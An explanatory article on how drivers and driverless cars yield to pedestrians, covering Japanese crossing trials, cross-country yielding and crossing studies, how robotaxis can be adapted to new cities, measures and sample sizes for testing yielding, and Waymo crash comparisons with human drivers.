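A trial in Funabashi, a city east of Tokyo, included a comparison. In January 2025, 吉村's team installed a beacon at a crossing on a four-lane road with a 40 km/h speed limit. When a pedestrian presses a button, yellow lights beside the road flash for ten seconds, so drivers don't have to guess whether the person wants to cross. The lights don't oblige drivers to stop as a red light would.

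The team filmed this crossing and another about 100 metres away for 24 hours before the installation and five times in the following year. They counted a vehicle as yielding if it stopped or slowed, so the rates are not comparable with JAF's.

| Vehicles that yielded | Before | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon flashing | – | 61.5% | 75.7% | 67.8% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
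| Beacon not flashing | 43.4% | 38.8% | 44.2% | 53.5% | 58.3% | 61.4% |
| Crossing without a beacon | 44.8% | 38.6% | 40.9% | 47.3% | 50.5% | 51.8% |

For the first nine months, drivers yielded significantly more often when the lights were flashing. After a year, the difference had shrunk to seven percentage points and was no longer statistically significant, mainly because drivers now yielded more often when the lights were off. The yielding rate with the lights off rose by 18 points, compared with seven at the crossing without a beacon. The beacon may therefore have made drivers more likely to yield even when nobody had pressed the button. At the end of the year, there were only about six presses for every 100 pedestrians.

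Taxi drivers seem to have changed most. With the lights off, the share of taxis that yielded rose from 39% to 75%, and that of ordinary cars from 42% to 57%. 吉村 suggests that taxi and bus drivers have more chances to see the beacon working because they pass the crossing repeatedly. Yielding improved little at night, when drivers yielded less often anyway.

The 11-point difference between the two crossings is uncertain because it rests on one day of filming before the beacon's installation and one day a year later. The team also distributed about 8,300 leaflets, which may have influenced drivers. But many drivers must have used both crossings, and if the beacon made them yield at the second one too, the comparison understates its effect.

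Cheaper changes can also work. In a University of Fukui project from 2020 to 2024, 川本, 山崎 and 寺内 tried to get more drivers on the side road to stop at three junctions without traffic lights. They moved stop lines forward, adjusted the width of crossings and laid coloured, textured paving. The effect differed between neighbourhoods and weakened slightly after the first weeks or months, but most of it lasted.

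### Rates in other countries

Figures from other countries come from much smaller counts, and differences in their methods affect the results. JAF's staff wait at ordinary crossings where drivers must stop. The Korea Transportation Safety Authority had pedestrians try to cross at five places in April 2021, when South Korean law did not yet require drivers to stop for someone who was only waiting. In France, Guéguen and colleagues' students stood at the crossing and looked just above the driver's head. Lee and colleagues watched ordinary pedestrians, and drivers had priority at the intersections they observed in Leeds and Athens.

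| Place | Where the pedestrian was | Vehicles that stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2021 | Crossing where drivers must stop | 30.6% |
| South Korea, 2021 | Crossing without traffic lights | 4.3% |
| France | Crossing on a city street | 55.1% |
| Munich, Germany | Zebra crossing | 55% |
| Munich, Germany | Intersection where drivers had priority | 21% |
| Athens, Greece | Intersection where drivers had priority | 9% |
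| Leeds, Britain | Intersection where drivers had priority | 7% |

The drivers Lee and colleagues observed in Leeds had no duty to stop, so the Leeds figure in the table does not show that British drivers ignore zebra crossings. The three European cities can be compared fairly only at intersections where drivers had priority, and there Munich's drivers stopped most often.

The South Korean stopping rate is very low, even allowing for the law. Jo reports in *Korea Transportation Safety Authority Announces Survey Results on Drivers' Compliance* that only eight of 185 vehicles stopped for someone trying to cross, and one of 73 stopped for someone who was waiting. Yet 92.1% of people in an earlier poll knew that drivers were required to stop at these crossings. Drivers' accounts of their own behavior are also a poor guide to how often they stop. In the Ibaraki survey, 77% of residents said they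 always or usually stopped, but the prefecture's police saw 44% of drivers stop for someone who gave no hand signal.

In Taiwan, 魏健宏, 陳祺 and 陳韋伃's *無號誌路口行人穿越行為特徵與車輛停讓行為分析* found that a large share of vehicles at junctions without traffic lights did not yield to pedestrians. Motorcycles were the least likely to yield, especially when going straight or turning right. A city's yielding rate can therefore depend on how many of its vehicles are motorcycles, and JAF leaves motorcycles out.

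### Why politeness is a poor guide

SoraNews24's *Only 30 percent of Japanese drivers stop for pedestrians at crosswalks* (2021) notes that Japan's reputation for good manners fits badly with the survey. Only 8% of drivers stopped in 2016, compared with 61% ten years later, though the reputation was the same in both years. A national reputation also doesn't explain the difference between Nagano and Okayama. Every foreign figure in the table above falls between Tochigi's rate in 2018 and Nagano's in 2024.

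A street's layout and the rule that applies there seem to be better predictors. In Munich, drivers stopped far more often at a zebra crossing than at intersections where they had priority. In South Korea, six of 70 vehicles stopped where wide and narrow roads met, but none of 79 did on single-lane roads. An official thought drivers at the junctions were already slowing down to join the other road.

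JAF's survey deliberately uses similar roads everywhere, so it provides little evidence about the effect of road layout. The differences between prefectures must come mainly from other factors, such as enforcement, what drivers expect of each other, or peculiarities of the two crossings surveyed in each one.

Speed probably matters as well. A driver needs about 69 metres to stop gently from 60 km/h, more than twice the distance needed from 40 km/h, so a faster driver has to notice the pedestrian and decide to stop from farther away. None of the counts described here varied speed alone, so they can't show how large the effect is.

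On 1 September 2026, Japan lowered the default speed limit from 60 to 30 km/h on narrow roads without a centre line, which make up about 70% of the country's ordinary roads, according to J-CAST ニュース's *「生活道路」法定速度60キロ→30キロに引き下げ* (2026). This change could help to show whether lower speed limits affect how often drivers stop for pedestrians. JAF surveys crossings on roads with a centre line, so someone else would need to count how many drivers stop on the roads where the limit fell.

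## Adapting a vehicle to another city or country

A company that takes its driverless cars from San Francisco to London or Tokyo has to decide which parts of their yielding behaviour to change. The table sorts the main candidates for change by how well their existing settings are likely to work in the new place.

| What may differ | Do settings from elsewhere carry over? |
|---|---|
| The law | No |
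| When pedestrians step out | Roughly, but the company should recalibrate its forecasts |
| How they read braking | Probably, though they may need clearer braking where few drivers stop |
| What signals and colours mean | Sometimes, and evidence on colours is scarce |
| How they treat a machine | Unknown on the street, though laboratory games show a difference |

A country is often too large a unit for these decisions. *The Future of Pedestrian Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2019) points out that driving norms differ between New York and Boston, and between cities and the countryside. Even under Japan's single traffic law, drivers stopped for pedestrians far more often in Nagano than in Okayama in 2021.

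### One pedestrian under three sets of rules

A driverless car that kept its Californian settings could break the law in Tokyo, because the two places have different rules on when a driver must stop at a marked crossing without traffic lights. On a literal reading of California law, a driver doesn't have to stop for a pedestrian waiting on the kerb until the pedestrian steps into the crosswalk. In Japan, the driver must stop if the pedestrian is about to cross. Britain's Highway Code says that drivers should give way to people waiting at a zebra crossing, and must do so once they are on it.

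A company can't tell from the local traffic rules alone what other drivers will do. Since 2022, Britain's Highway Code has said that drivers turning into a side road should give way to people waiting to cross it. In *Yield decisions and perceived right-of-way at junctions*, Poulter, O'Toole and Christie (2026) say it is unclear how the recent priority changes have affected drivers' judgements. A robotaxi in London that follows the new rule may surprise the driver behind it, as the lawful stop in Denver did.

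### When people step out

*Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) compares fairly directly when people cross in the two countries. It analyses an experiment in which 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo wore virtual-reality headsets and walked across the same simulated two-lane street. Cars came from both directions at 30 km/h, between 2.5 and 8.5 seconds apart, and stopped only at a zebra crossing. Each person crossed 60 times, sometimes with simulated pedestrians beside them.

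| | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Median accepted gap, crossing alone | 6.5 s | 6.5 s |
| Range of the middle half of accepted gaps | 3.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Median wait before crossing | 9.5 s | 12.7 s |
| Median walking speed | 1.43 m/s | 1.48 m/s |

The Japanese participants were more cautious than the Germans. They waited longer and passed up more gaps. Compared with Germans who had passed up the same number of gaps, they also accepted larger ones on average. After passing up more than five gaps, the Germans accepted gaps averaging 5.4 to 5.8 seconds, compared with 5.8 to 6.2 seconds for the Japanese.

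That difference of about 0.4 seconds is small compared with the differences between individuals. At 30 km/h, a car covers 3.3 metres in 0.4 seconds. Even when trained and tested within one country, Zhang and colleagues' best models were wrong by about a second on average. How long a particular person has been waiting, and which gaps she has refused, can therefore be more useful to a car than the country she is in. The neural networks relied mainly on this kind of information in both countries, and they worked best of the models when trained in one country and tested in the other.

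Other pedestrians influenced the German and Japanese participants differently. When simulated companions crossed in a risky four-second gap, the median gap the Germans accepted fell from 6.5 to 5.5 seconds. The Japanese median stayed at 6.5 seconds, but a quarter of their crossings used gaps of 4.5 seconds or less, compared with 5.5 seconds or less when they crossed alone.

*Decision-making processes underlying pedestrian behaviours at signalised crossing* (2018) studied groups of at least ten people at three crossings with traffic lights in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya. According to *Longitudinal Effects of External Communication of Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Kornmüller and colleagues, 2024), the study found that Japanese pedestrians followed others less than French pedestrians did, and crossed faster when they walked against a red light. Where people readily follow one another, software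 should raise its estimate of how likely everyone at the kerb is to cross as soon as the first person steps out.

### What dashcams can measure

A company can't learn what to expect in one city from experiments in two others. In *Pedestrian Planet*, Alam, Martens and Bazilinskyy (2025) tried to cover the whole world with 4,122 hours of YouTube dashcam video from 233 countries and territories. Their software tracked people who moved across the middle of the picture, measured how long they had stood still before crossing, and estimated their speed using the average height in their country.

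Pedestrians worldwide waited an average of 3.18 seconds before crossing and walked at an average of 1.20 m/s. The longest average wait was 6.44 seconds, in Qatar, and the fastest average speed was 1.69 m/s, in China. Crossing a lane 3.5 metres wide would take 2.1 seconds at the Chinese average speed and 2.9 seconds at the world average. A car that assumed the Chinese speed everywhere would start moving while slower pedestrians were still in the lane.

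Pedestrians' waiting times are hard to interpret. Pedestrians waited 3.42 seconds in Bangladesh and 3.40 in the Netherlands, though the two countries have very different streets. A Dutch pedestrian might be waiting for a traffic light and a Bangladeshi one for a gap in dense traffic. The software can't distinguish people who hesitated out of caution from those who waited because no driver would stop. Income inequality and road deaths each had a correlation of less than 0.2 with crossing speed, so each explains less than 4% of the variation in speed between countries.

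*A global dataset of continuous urban dashcam driving* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) is a larger collection, with 20,276 hours of ordinary driving from 7,103 places and no edited clips. A company could use it to find cities where pedestrians move unusually fast or wait unusually long, and then send people to find out why. The dataset excludes crashes, so it can't show which behaviour is dangerous.

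### How far braking carries over

Pedestrians everywhere see a braking car in much the same way, because how quickly it appears to grow as it approaches depends on its size, distance and speed. Early, gentle braking should therefore be a good starting point in a new city.

*Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 15 people in Alcalá de Henares, Spain, and 15 in Sydney. In virtual reality, an automated car approached a crosswalk and began to brake at the same place each time. It stopped gently from 18 km/h, stopped hard from 30 km/h, or braked too weakly from 30 km/h and rolled through the crosswalk.

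In both cities, people stepped into the lane when the car was farther away if it braked gently, possibly because the gently braking car was also slower. The Spaniards were bolder, stepping out when the car was significantly farther away in six of the nine combinations of braking and companions' behaviour. But the two groups were small and used different headsets. And because 60% of the Sydney participants were of Asian origin, the comparison is between residents of two cities rather than two clearly separate cultures.

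Pedestrians in different cities may perceive braking in the same way but draw different conclusions from it. Suppose that a slight drop in speed is three times as likely from a driver who is going to stop as from one who isn't. In Nagano, where 85.2% of drivers stopped in 2021, a pedestrian could then be about 95% sure that a slowing car would stop for her. In Okayama, where 10.3% stopped, she could be only about 26% sure. The threefold ratio is invented, but the calculation shows why a car may have to brake earlier and more visibly in a city where drivers rarely yield.

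### Signals in another country

Colley and colleagues compared how Germans and Americans responded to a cyan bumper light that pulsed when an automated car was yielding. The 28 participants controlled a simulated pedestrian with a mouse and keyboard on three days within a week. The light improved trust, understanding and feeling of safety about equally in both countries. Americans tended to take more risks than Germans and reported less mental effort.

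An online experiment by Colley and colleagues provides encouraging but limited evidence that the same signal can work in both Germany and the United States. Participants weren't physically walking, and the results differed from those of 24 Germans who did a similar experiment in virtual reality. Colley and colleagues chose the two countries because their traffic cultures are fairly similar, and they expect larger differences elsewhere.

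Experiments that include China have had mixed results. In a video study by Joisten and colleagues, described by Colley and colleagues, a symbol of a walking person had a consistent effect on trust and willingness to cross among German and Chinese participants. In virtual-reality trials in the United States, Germany and China, a pulsing light band helped American and German participants recognise that a car was yielding, but not Chinese participants, some of whom took the slow pulse for a warning or decoration. The symbol may be more dependable because a walking figure already appears on pedestrian traffic lights, whereas people have to learn what a pulse means.

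Lanzer and colleagues, also summarised by Colley and colleagues, showed people in Germany and China videos of an automated delivery vehicle that communicated politely or less politely. Politeness increased trust and acceptance in both countries, but it made only the Chinese participants more likely to comply with the vehicle's requests.

Colley and colleagues used only cyan light, so their results can't show whether another colour would have worked better in either country. Until a study compares colours directly, a company has to start with the colours that local lighting rules allow and then ask local people what they think the light means.

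In *From Ambiguous Intentions to Reassuring Yielding*, Wang and Huang (2026) design how a car yields to pedestrians around the Confucian idea of Li, which covers ritual, etiquette and proper conduct. They collected more than 50,000 comments from four Chinese websites, selected 1,229 about yielding to pedestrians, and sorted them into three themes. "Norm", which covers rules and predictability, made up 58% of the coded material. "Vitality", the rhythm of an encounter, made up 25%, and "Modesty", which includes goodwill and mutual yielding, made up 16%.

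Proposed adaptations include braking that adjusts to a pedestrian's walking speed and a light that pulses in time with their steps. For someone who seems anxious, the car would stop farther away and use warmer colours. Stopping farther back for a hesitant person is sensible in any country. A pulse that changes with each pedestrian is riskier, because people learn a signal most easily when it always looks the same.

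Wang and Huang didn't test the design on pedestrians. The comments also only partly support a specifically Chinese approach, because they are mostly about rules and predictability, which people elsewhere want from drivers too. Some commenters saw differences within China, praising Hangzhou's drivers for yielding and complaining about a car in Beijing that didn't brake. A single driving style for the whole country could therefore be wrong in one of those cities.

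### Cooperation with machines in Japan and the United States

If people in some countries are less willing to take advantage of machines, a cautious car could get through their streets more easily. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, by Karpus and colleagues (2025), tested for such a difference by repeating two games from the researchers' earlier work on algorithm exploitation. 600 people in Japan played the games, and their results were compared with those of 604 people from the earlier American experiments.

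Each person played the Trust game or the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with either an anonymous person or an AI that cooperated as often as human players in that country had.

| Who cooperated | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI | US, with a person | US, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

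The second player's choice in the Trust game is the clearest test, because that player knows the partner has cooperated and can either share the points or take them all. Americans were 41 percentage points less likely to share with an AI than with a person. In Japan the difference was 10 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The difference between the countries was statistically significant in this game but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

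Players also rated their feelings about the result from 0 to 6. After exploiting an AI, Japanese players rated their guilt at 2.5 on average and Americans at 0.7. Americans felt guiltier about exploiting a person, at 1.5, while Japanese players felt about equally guilty in both cases. Guilt may explain why fewer people in Japan exploited the AI, but the study shows only a correlation. The researchers mention other possible reasons, including a greater concern for reputation in Japan or a tendency to think of the person who might benefit from the machine.

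People in Japan may still exploit machines. If the true difference there were as large as the one observed, a study of this size would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The evidence is stronger that the difference was smaller in Japan than in the United States.

Like the earlier experiments, these one-shot online games are very different from a real crossing. The Japanese data were collected in the summer of 2021 and the American data in an earlier experiment, so the difference in timing may also affect the comparison. Attitudes may have changed since chatbots became common. The AI's points benefited nobody, whereas a robotaxi often has a passenger. Two countries also can't represent East and West. The paper cites research in which people in China considered it more acceptable to mistreat automated vehicles than human-driven ones.

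In LMU's *Philosophy* (2025), a press release about the study, Karpus suggests that if people in Japan respect robots as they do humans, driverless taxis might become common in Tokyo long before they do in Berlin, London or New York. This is conjecture, and California already has a large robotaxi service despite how Americans behaved in these games.

Observations of people near apparently driverless cars are closer to real traffic conditions. In their ghost-driver study, Li and colleagues found that Dutch pedestrians changed their behaviour when they met such a car, and compared the results with earlier data from the United States and Mexico. Noticing that there was no driver was the only significant predictor of whether someone believed the car was autonomous. A company comparing two cities should therefore record how many people notice the missing driver, or it could mistake a difference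 in attention for a difference in local road customs.

### What companies have adjusted

Waymo said it made its cars more assertive partly because of San Francisco's busy traffic, and WeRide uses an ordinary horn in China, in line with local habits. Either choice might not suit London or Tokyo. Cars that pull away promptly may keep traffic moving in San Francisco but startle pedestrians who expect a driver to wait until they reach the pavement. Pedestrians can also take a horn as a threat, even if people in another city would ignore it.

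Companies also choose different external signals. Tran and colleagues attribute Waymo's roof display and Mercedes-Benz's turquoise lamps to decisions by each company, not to a coordinated standard. The lack of added signals on most robotaxis in China is therefore not evidence that pedestrians there don't need them.

The most definite changes for London and Tokyo come from the road rules. Cars in both cities drive on the left, so a pedestrian stepping off the kerb of a two-way street first meets traffic from her right. Software that learned from American video where people look before crossing will wrongly expect them to look left first. In Tokyo, the car must also stop for a person waiting at a crossing, no matter how confidently its software predicts that she would let it pass.

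### A working procedure

A company can start by having people drive its cars in the new city while the software predicts what pedestrians will do but doesn't control the cars. Engineers then compare the predictions with what the pedestrians did. Roadside cameras should record some of the same crossings, because a car's own sensors show only how people behave around that car.

About 100 encounters are enough to estimate a yielding rate or a stepping-out rate to within ten percentage points, and about 400 to within five. The company needs these numbers for each kind of place it wants to treat separately, such as zebra crossings, side roads and streets near schools. Older people, children and people with disabilities also need separate attention, since an average over all pedestrians can hide differences between groups.

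A poor forecast matters most when it changes the car's decision. With the penalties in the earlier example, a car 45 metres from a pedestrian should keep its speed if the chance that she steps out is 4%, but slow down if it is 10%. If the software forecasts 4% in a city where people like her step out 10% of the time, the car will keep its speed when it should slow down. Correcting the forecasts is safer than adjusting the penalties until the car seems to behave properly, because the penalties reflect how much the company cares about hurting someone, which shouldn't vary by city.

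| Setting | How to choose it in a new city |
|---|---|
| Being able to stop for anyone visible at the kerb | Same everywhere |
| Staying still while someone is in front of the car | Same everywhere |
| Completing a stop after signalling it | Same everywhere |
| Whom the car must stop for | Local law, as a minimum |
| The chance that someone will step out | Local observations |
| How early to slow and how far back to stop | Local observations, within the fixed limits |
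| Lights, words and sounds | Local law, then trials with local people |

The company then has to keep measuring how often local drivers stop, because settings based on their behavior can be out of date within a year. Japan's national stopping rate doubled between the 2018 and 2019 surveys. To detect a rise from 50% to 60% reliably, observers need nearly 400 encounters before the change and nearly 400 after it.

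Robotaxis can themselves cause drift in pedestrian behavior. If they often drive past people at a crossing, fewer people will try to cross, and if they always stop, pedestrians may step out sooner. Comparing these crossings with similar ones that robotaxis seldom use would help a company separate its own influence from a citywide change. Any retraining that makes the cars yield less should require engineers' approval.

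### Whether to copy a bad local norm

In a city where few drivers stop for pedestrians, a company could make its cars follow that custom. The main argument for this is that an unexpected stop can endanger both the pedestrian and the people behind the car. The local arrangement, in which pedestrians wait for a gap and nobody brakes sharply, may also work, and a foreign company that ignores it could cause confusion.

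A person waiting to cross often has a legal right to do so, even where most drivers ignore it. In a 2021 survey by the Japan Automobile Federation, 12.1% of drivers in Tokyo stopped for pedestrians waiting to cross. A robotaxi that stopped at the same rate would drive past about 88 of every 100 people it was legally required to stop for.

Bad norms can also change quickly. In 2018, hardly any drivers in Tochigi stopped for pedestrians. A car that had learned from them and kept those settings would have yielded far less often than local drivers did five years later.

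A fleet that yields can also make waits much shorter in the places where pedestrians now wait longest. If each driver independently has a 12.1% chance of stopping, an average of 7.3 cars pass a pedestrian before one stops. If a tenth of the traffic were robotaxis that always stopped, the average would fall to 3.8. If drivers follow each other's example, more of them might then stop too.

The safety argument is a better reason to change how a car stops than to let it drive past pedestrians. Where other drivers don't expect a stop, the car can brake earlier and stop farther back from the crossing. If that still isn't safe enough on a fast road with several lanes, the company can route its cars elsewhere until the city improves the crossing.

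Copying a local norm is much easier to defend when the norm is more generous to pedestrians than the law. In Munich, for example, some drivers stop for pedestrians even where the driver has priority, and a robotaxi there can reasonably do the same when the road behind it is clear.

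## Testing whether a vehicle yields well

A tester at a crossing can count how many robotaxis stop, time how long pedestrians wait, or ask them how safe they felt. A car can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a fair test needs several.

### What to measure

| Measure | What the tester records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding rate | The share of cars that stop or slow for someone waiting | How late or abruptly they did it |
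| Time until she starts to cross | The seconds from her arrival at the kerb to her first step onto the road | People who give up and walk away |
| Aborted crossings | How often someone steps out, then stops or goes back | People who never dare to step out |
| Needless stops | Stops for people who don't want to cross | What a person wanted, unless someone asks |
| Smallest time separation | The seconds between one party leaving the shared patch of road and the other reaching it | The car's speed |
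| Hard braking | How often braking exceeds a limit, such as 3 m/s² | Cars that should have braked and didn't |
| Pedestrians' ratings | Scores for safety, trust and clarity | Dangers the pedestrian did not notice |

These measures need exact definitions. *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports* (2026), a virtual-reality study, starts timing the wait when a pedestrian first intends to cross. An observer on a street can't see an intention, so they have to start timing at a visible event, such as the pedestrian's arrival at the kerb.

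To count aborted crossings, a tester can use the rule in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, under which a pedestrian yields if she stops or holds back because of the vehicle instead of completing the crossing. The tester should count each person only once. Soni and Fox kept only one action from a pedestrian's final position, because someone who had stopped to let the vehicle pass would otherwise have appeared to yield repeatedly.

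Post-encroachment time is the time between a pedestrian leaving a car's path and the car reaching the place where she crossed. If a car has stopped 2.5 metres short of that place and pulls away at 1.5 m/s² as soon as she is clear, it gets there 1.8 seconds later. A car that holds a steady 40 km/h and is 20 metres away when she clears its path has the same post-encroachment time, but she would have been in far more danger if she had stumbled. Testers should therefore record the car's speed as well.

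Time-to-collision, the time left before a crash if nobody changes speed, can make an ordinary stop look like a near miss. In the Leeds experiment, the yielding car's apparent time to arrival fell to 1.4 seconds shortly before it stopped. If a pedestrian were already in the car's path, a tester who treated anything under 1.5 seconds as a near miss would include this stop.

Counting hard braking favours a car that never stops for pedestrians, so it helps to calculate the braking the car would have needed as well as the braking it used. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026) describes a measure that compares the deceleration a vehicle needs with the most it can achieve. A car travelling at 40 km/h, 15 metres from someone's path, needs to brake at 4.1 m/s² to stop in time, which is about half of what good brakes can manage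 on a dry road. The same figure would be much more worrying for a loaded truck, because it can't brake as hard.

### How one score improves at another's expense

In an invented example, 100 people are standing near a kerb and 40 of them want to cross. With one setting, a car stops for 38 of those 40 and for 24 of the other 60. With a more selective setting, it stops for 30 of the 40 and 6 of the 60. The selective setting results in 18 fewer needless stops, but it lowers the yielding rate from 95% to 75%. This trade-off applies to any car that can't perfectly predict who wants to cross.

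Early braking can also make the time separation worse. In the earlier example, where a car brakes at 1.5 m/s² from 40 km/h, a pedestrian who sets off after three seconds saves 4.4 seconds compared with waiting for the car to stop. However, the car is still moving when she gets clear. If its stopping line is 2.5 metres from her path and it accelerates as soon as she is out of the way, the separation is 1.3 seconds, compared with 1.8 if she had waited for it to stop. A company that tried only to maximise separation would end up with cars that make people wait.

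Ratings can change independently of all the other measures. In *eHMI for All*, a light strip made pedestrians feel much safer without changing when they stepped out. A pedestrian may also rate a car highly even though it stopped abruptly and nearly caused a crash behind it.

### How many encounters are enough

If a tester sees 3 of 10 cars stop, the true yielding rate could easily be well above or below 30%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range. For an observed share *p* in *n* encounters, its limits are

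(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, this gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. The simpler textbook formula breaks down in small samples. If none of 10 cars stopped, it would give a range of exactly zero to zero, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28%.

| Cars that stopped | 95% interval |
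|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 30 of 100 | 22% to 40% |
| 96 of 320 | 25% to 35% |

Estimating a yielding rate near 30% to within five percentage points takes about 320 encounters. A rate near 50% takes about 385, and one near 90% only about 140. A test the size of Fowler's, with 6 stops in 20 attempts, narrows the rate only to between roughly 15% and 52%.

These numbers are right only if encounters are independent, but encounters on the same afternoon share weather, traffic and often software. If the outcomes of *m* encounters from one visit have a correlation of *r*, the tester needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many encounters. With 20 encounters per visit and a correlation of 0.05, that is 1.95 times as many, so 320 becomes about 620. Making more visits with only ten encounters each would reduce the total to about 460, because the sample would include more of the variation between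 days.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Video ratings | Comparing many designs cheaply | Nobody has to cross |
| Virtual reality | Repeating dangerous situations exactly | Nobody can get hurt |
| Ghost-driver studies | Seeing how unsuspecting people react | A human is driving |
| Test tracks | Checking the real car's detection and braking | Little or no ordinary traffic |
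| Street observation | Seeing what people normally do | The observer has to guess what they want |
| Company logs | Finding rare events and exact speeds | The company controls what outsiders see |

Virtual reality allows experiments that would be unethical on a road. The port study puts people under time pressure among automated vehicles of different sizes while restricting their view. A track test, preferably with a dummy, can show whether the real car would detect someone in that position. The software must be tested on a track or a street at some point, because a hidden person drives the car in a ghost-driver study.

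*Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (2026) uses recordings of real traffic to study how pedestrians change speed from moment to moment as an automated vehicle approaches. A roadside count of yielding cars would miss these details, so a pedestrian who hesitates for half a second and then crosses would be counted as a success. A car's own logs could also show the hesitation, but they would not show people who avoid the crossing because robotaxis use it.

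Results from different methods are hard to combine. Tran and colleagues considered statistically pooling the experiments on external signals but decided against it because researchers defined measures with the same name differently and often didn't report effect sizes.

### Why signals look better in virtual reality

Tran and colleagues cite a review by Rouchitsas and Alm, which found that virtual reality studies tend to produce clear, positive results for external signals, while studies with physical prototypes and ghost-driver set-ups produce more varied and sometimes inconclusive ones. This difference has several plausible explanations. A simulated light has no glare or dirt to obscure it, and often there is only one car to look at. The car approaches the same way every time, so even a small effect is easy to detect. Participants who see a car with a glowing strip in one trial and without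 it in the next can also guess what the experiment is about.

A virtual-reality headset may make braking harder to see. When a car 45 metres away at 40 km/h starts braking at 2 m/s², after one second it is one metre farther away than it would have been at constant speed. This makes its image about 5 minutes of arc narrower, which is five times the finest detail normal eyesight can resolve but less than two pixels in a headset that shows 20 pixels per degree. The headset obscures a bright signal much less, so people have more reason to rely on the signal than they would on a street.

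Tests with real cars have the opposite problem. To keep participants safe, researchers use low speeds and gentle braking, which leave little for a signal to improve. They also run fewer trials, and sunlight and wind make conditions less consistent. An inconclusive result may therefore mean that the experiment was too small, not that the signal doesn't work. A signal that helps in virtual reality is worth trying on a real car, but researchers have to measure how much it helps on the street.

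Testing a signal over repeated encounters shows whether its benefit lasts. At the Funabashi crossing, the difference in yielding with the beacon on and off shrank from 23 points after one month to 7 after a year. People who see a signal every day may also become quicker to understand it, bolder in front of the car or less careful about checking its speed. To tell these effects apart, a researcher could bring the same people back over several weeks and, in virtual reality, have the signal come on once for a car that doesn't stop.

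### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo publishes a count of crashes that injured pedestrians. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, has independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers but gives no separate figure for pedestrians.

| | Waymo's figures | IIHS's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
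| What counts | Pedestrian crashes with an injury | Any crash that people would usually report to the police |
| Waymo's crashes | 7 | 64 |
| Expected from human drivers | 93 | About 203 |
| Difference | 93% fewer | 68% fewer |
| 95% interval | 84% to 97% fewer | 60% to 76% fewer |

The intervals are simple calculations that account only for chance variation in Waymo's crash count and treat the human figures as exact. Chance clearly can't explain either difference. Waymo's cars had one pedestrian injury crash per 39 million miles, compared with one per 2.9 million expected from human drivers.

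Waymo derives its benchmark from police reports and annual mileage in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the figure for human drivers because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. That estimate is national and may not fit pedestrian crashes in these cities. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would still be about 63 crashes, and Waymo's seven would be 89% fewer.

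The IIHS researchers had to read crash narratives and judge which incidents an ordinary person would have reported. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, call this method unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the result also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain San Francisco's figure, and also objects in its headline that human drivers are a low standard.

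Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars, so unexpected stops like the one in Denver don't seem to have made these crashes more common overall.

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects objections from independent researchers. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan points out that Waymo controls what it releases and that its cars have mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo replies that it publishes its crash and location data. Its benchmark partly accounts for the slower streets by using similar areas, but doesn't adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

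Phil Koopman argues that companies should start counting miles and crashes again after each major software update, because an update can make the cars more dangerous. If an update doubled the rate of pedestrian injuries, Waymo would still expect only one such crash every 19 million miles, so millions of miles could pass before anyone noticed. Koopman also objects that many of Waymo's miles carry no passenger who could be hurt. That matters for injuries in general but not for pedestrian injuries, because an empty car can injure a pedestrian just as easily as a full one.

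Driverless cars have also driven too few miles for a clear comparison of their death rate with that of human drivers. By January 2026, Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, noted that this is a higher rate than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. But with only two crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will need about two billion miles.

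These figures don't cover other companies' robotaxis. IIHS identified 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise's cars and 10 involving Zoox's, but couldn't calculate crash rates because neither company released its mileage. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian 20 feet (6 metres) after another driver knocked the person into its path.

### The pedestrian who steps back

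A car hits a pedestrian only when it fails to yield and the pedestrian fails to get out of its way. Imagine one fleet that fails to yield to 10% of pedestrians and hits one in 10,000 of those. Another fails to yield to 50%, but people have learned not to trust it, so it hits only one in 50,000 of those. Both fleets hit one person in every 100,000 encounters, but the second makes five times as many people wait or jump back.

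In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, pedestrians yielded in nearly half of the avoidance events with automated vehicles.

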